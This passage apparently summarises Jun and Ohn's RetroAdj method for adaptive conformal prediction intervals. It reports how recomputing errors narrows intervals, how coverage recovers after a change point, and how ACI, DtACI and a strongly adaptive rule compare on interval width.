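Recomputing the errors made the intervals 30 per cent narrower on the linear data and 19 per cent narrower on the nonlinear data. Part of the reduction came from removing unnecessary coverage. For normal errors, reducing coverage from 0.952 to 0.904 would by itself narrow an interval by about 16 per cent.

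Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of rounds until coverage returns to its target. They show coverage averaged over 250 rounds. This average stayed close to the target after the change, but it could hide a brief drop. The method also kept coverage nearly constant on AIG's share price before and after the 2008 crisis. But it requires a suitable window length and works only with models that have a leave-one-out formula of this kind.

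RetroAdj works with any rule for setting the level, so Jun and Ohn also compared the rules. On the linear data, the mean interval width was 4.13 with ACI and 4.16 with DtACI when they kept the old errors, and 2.89 and 2.92 when they recomputed them. A strongly adaptive rule gave 3.87 with the old errors and 3.04 with the recomputed ones. Sharing weight among step sizes, as DtACI does, therefore made almost no difference in this test, but with only one change point there was little need to vary the step size.
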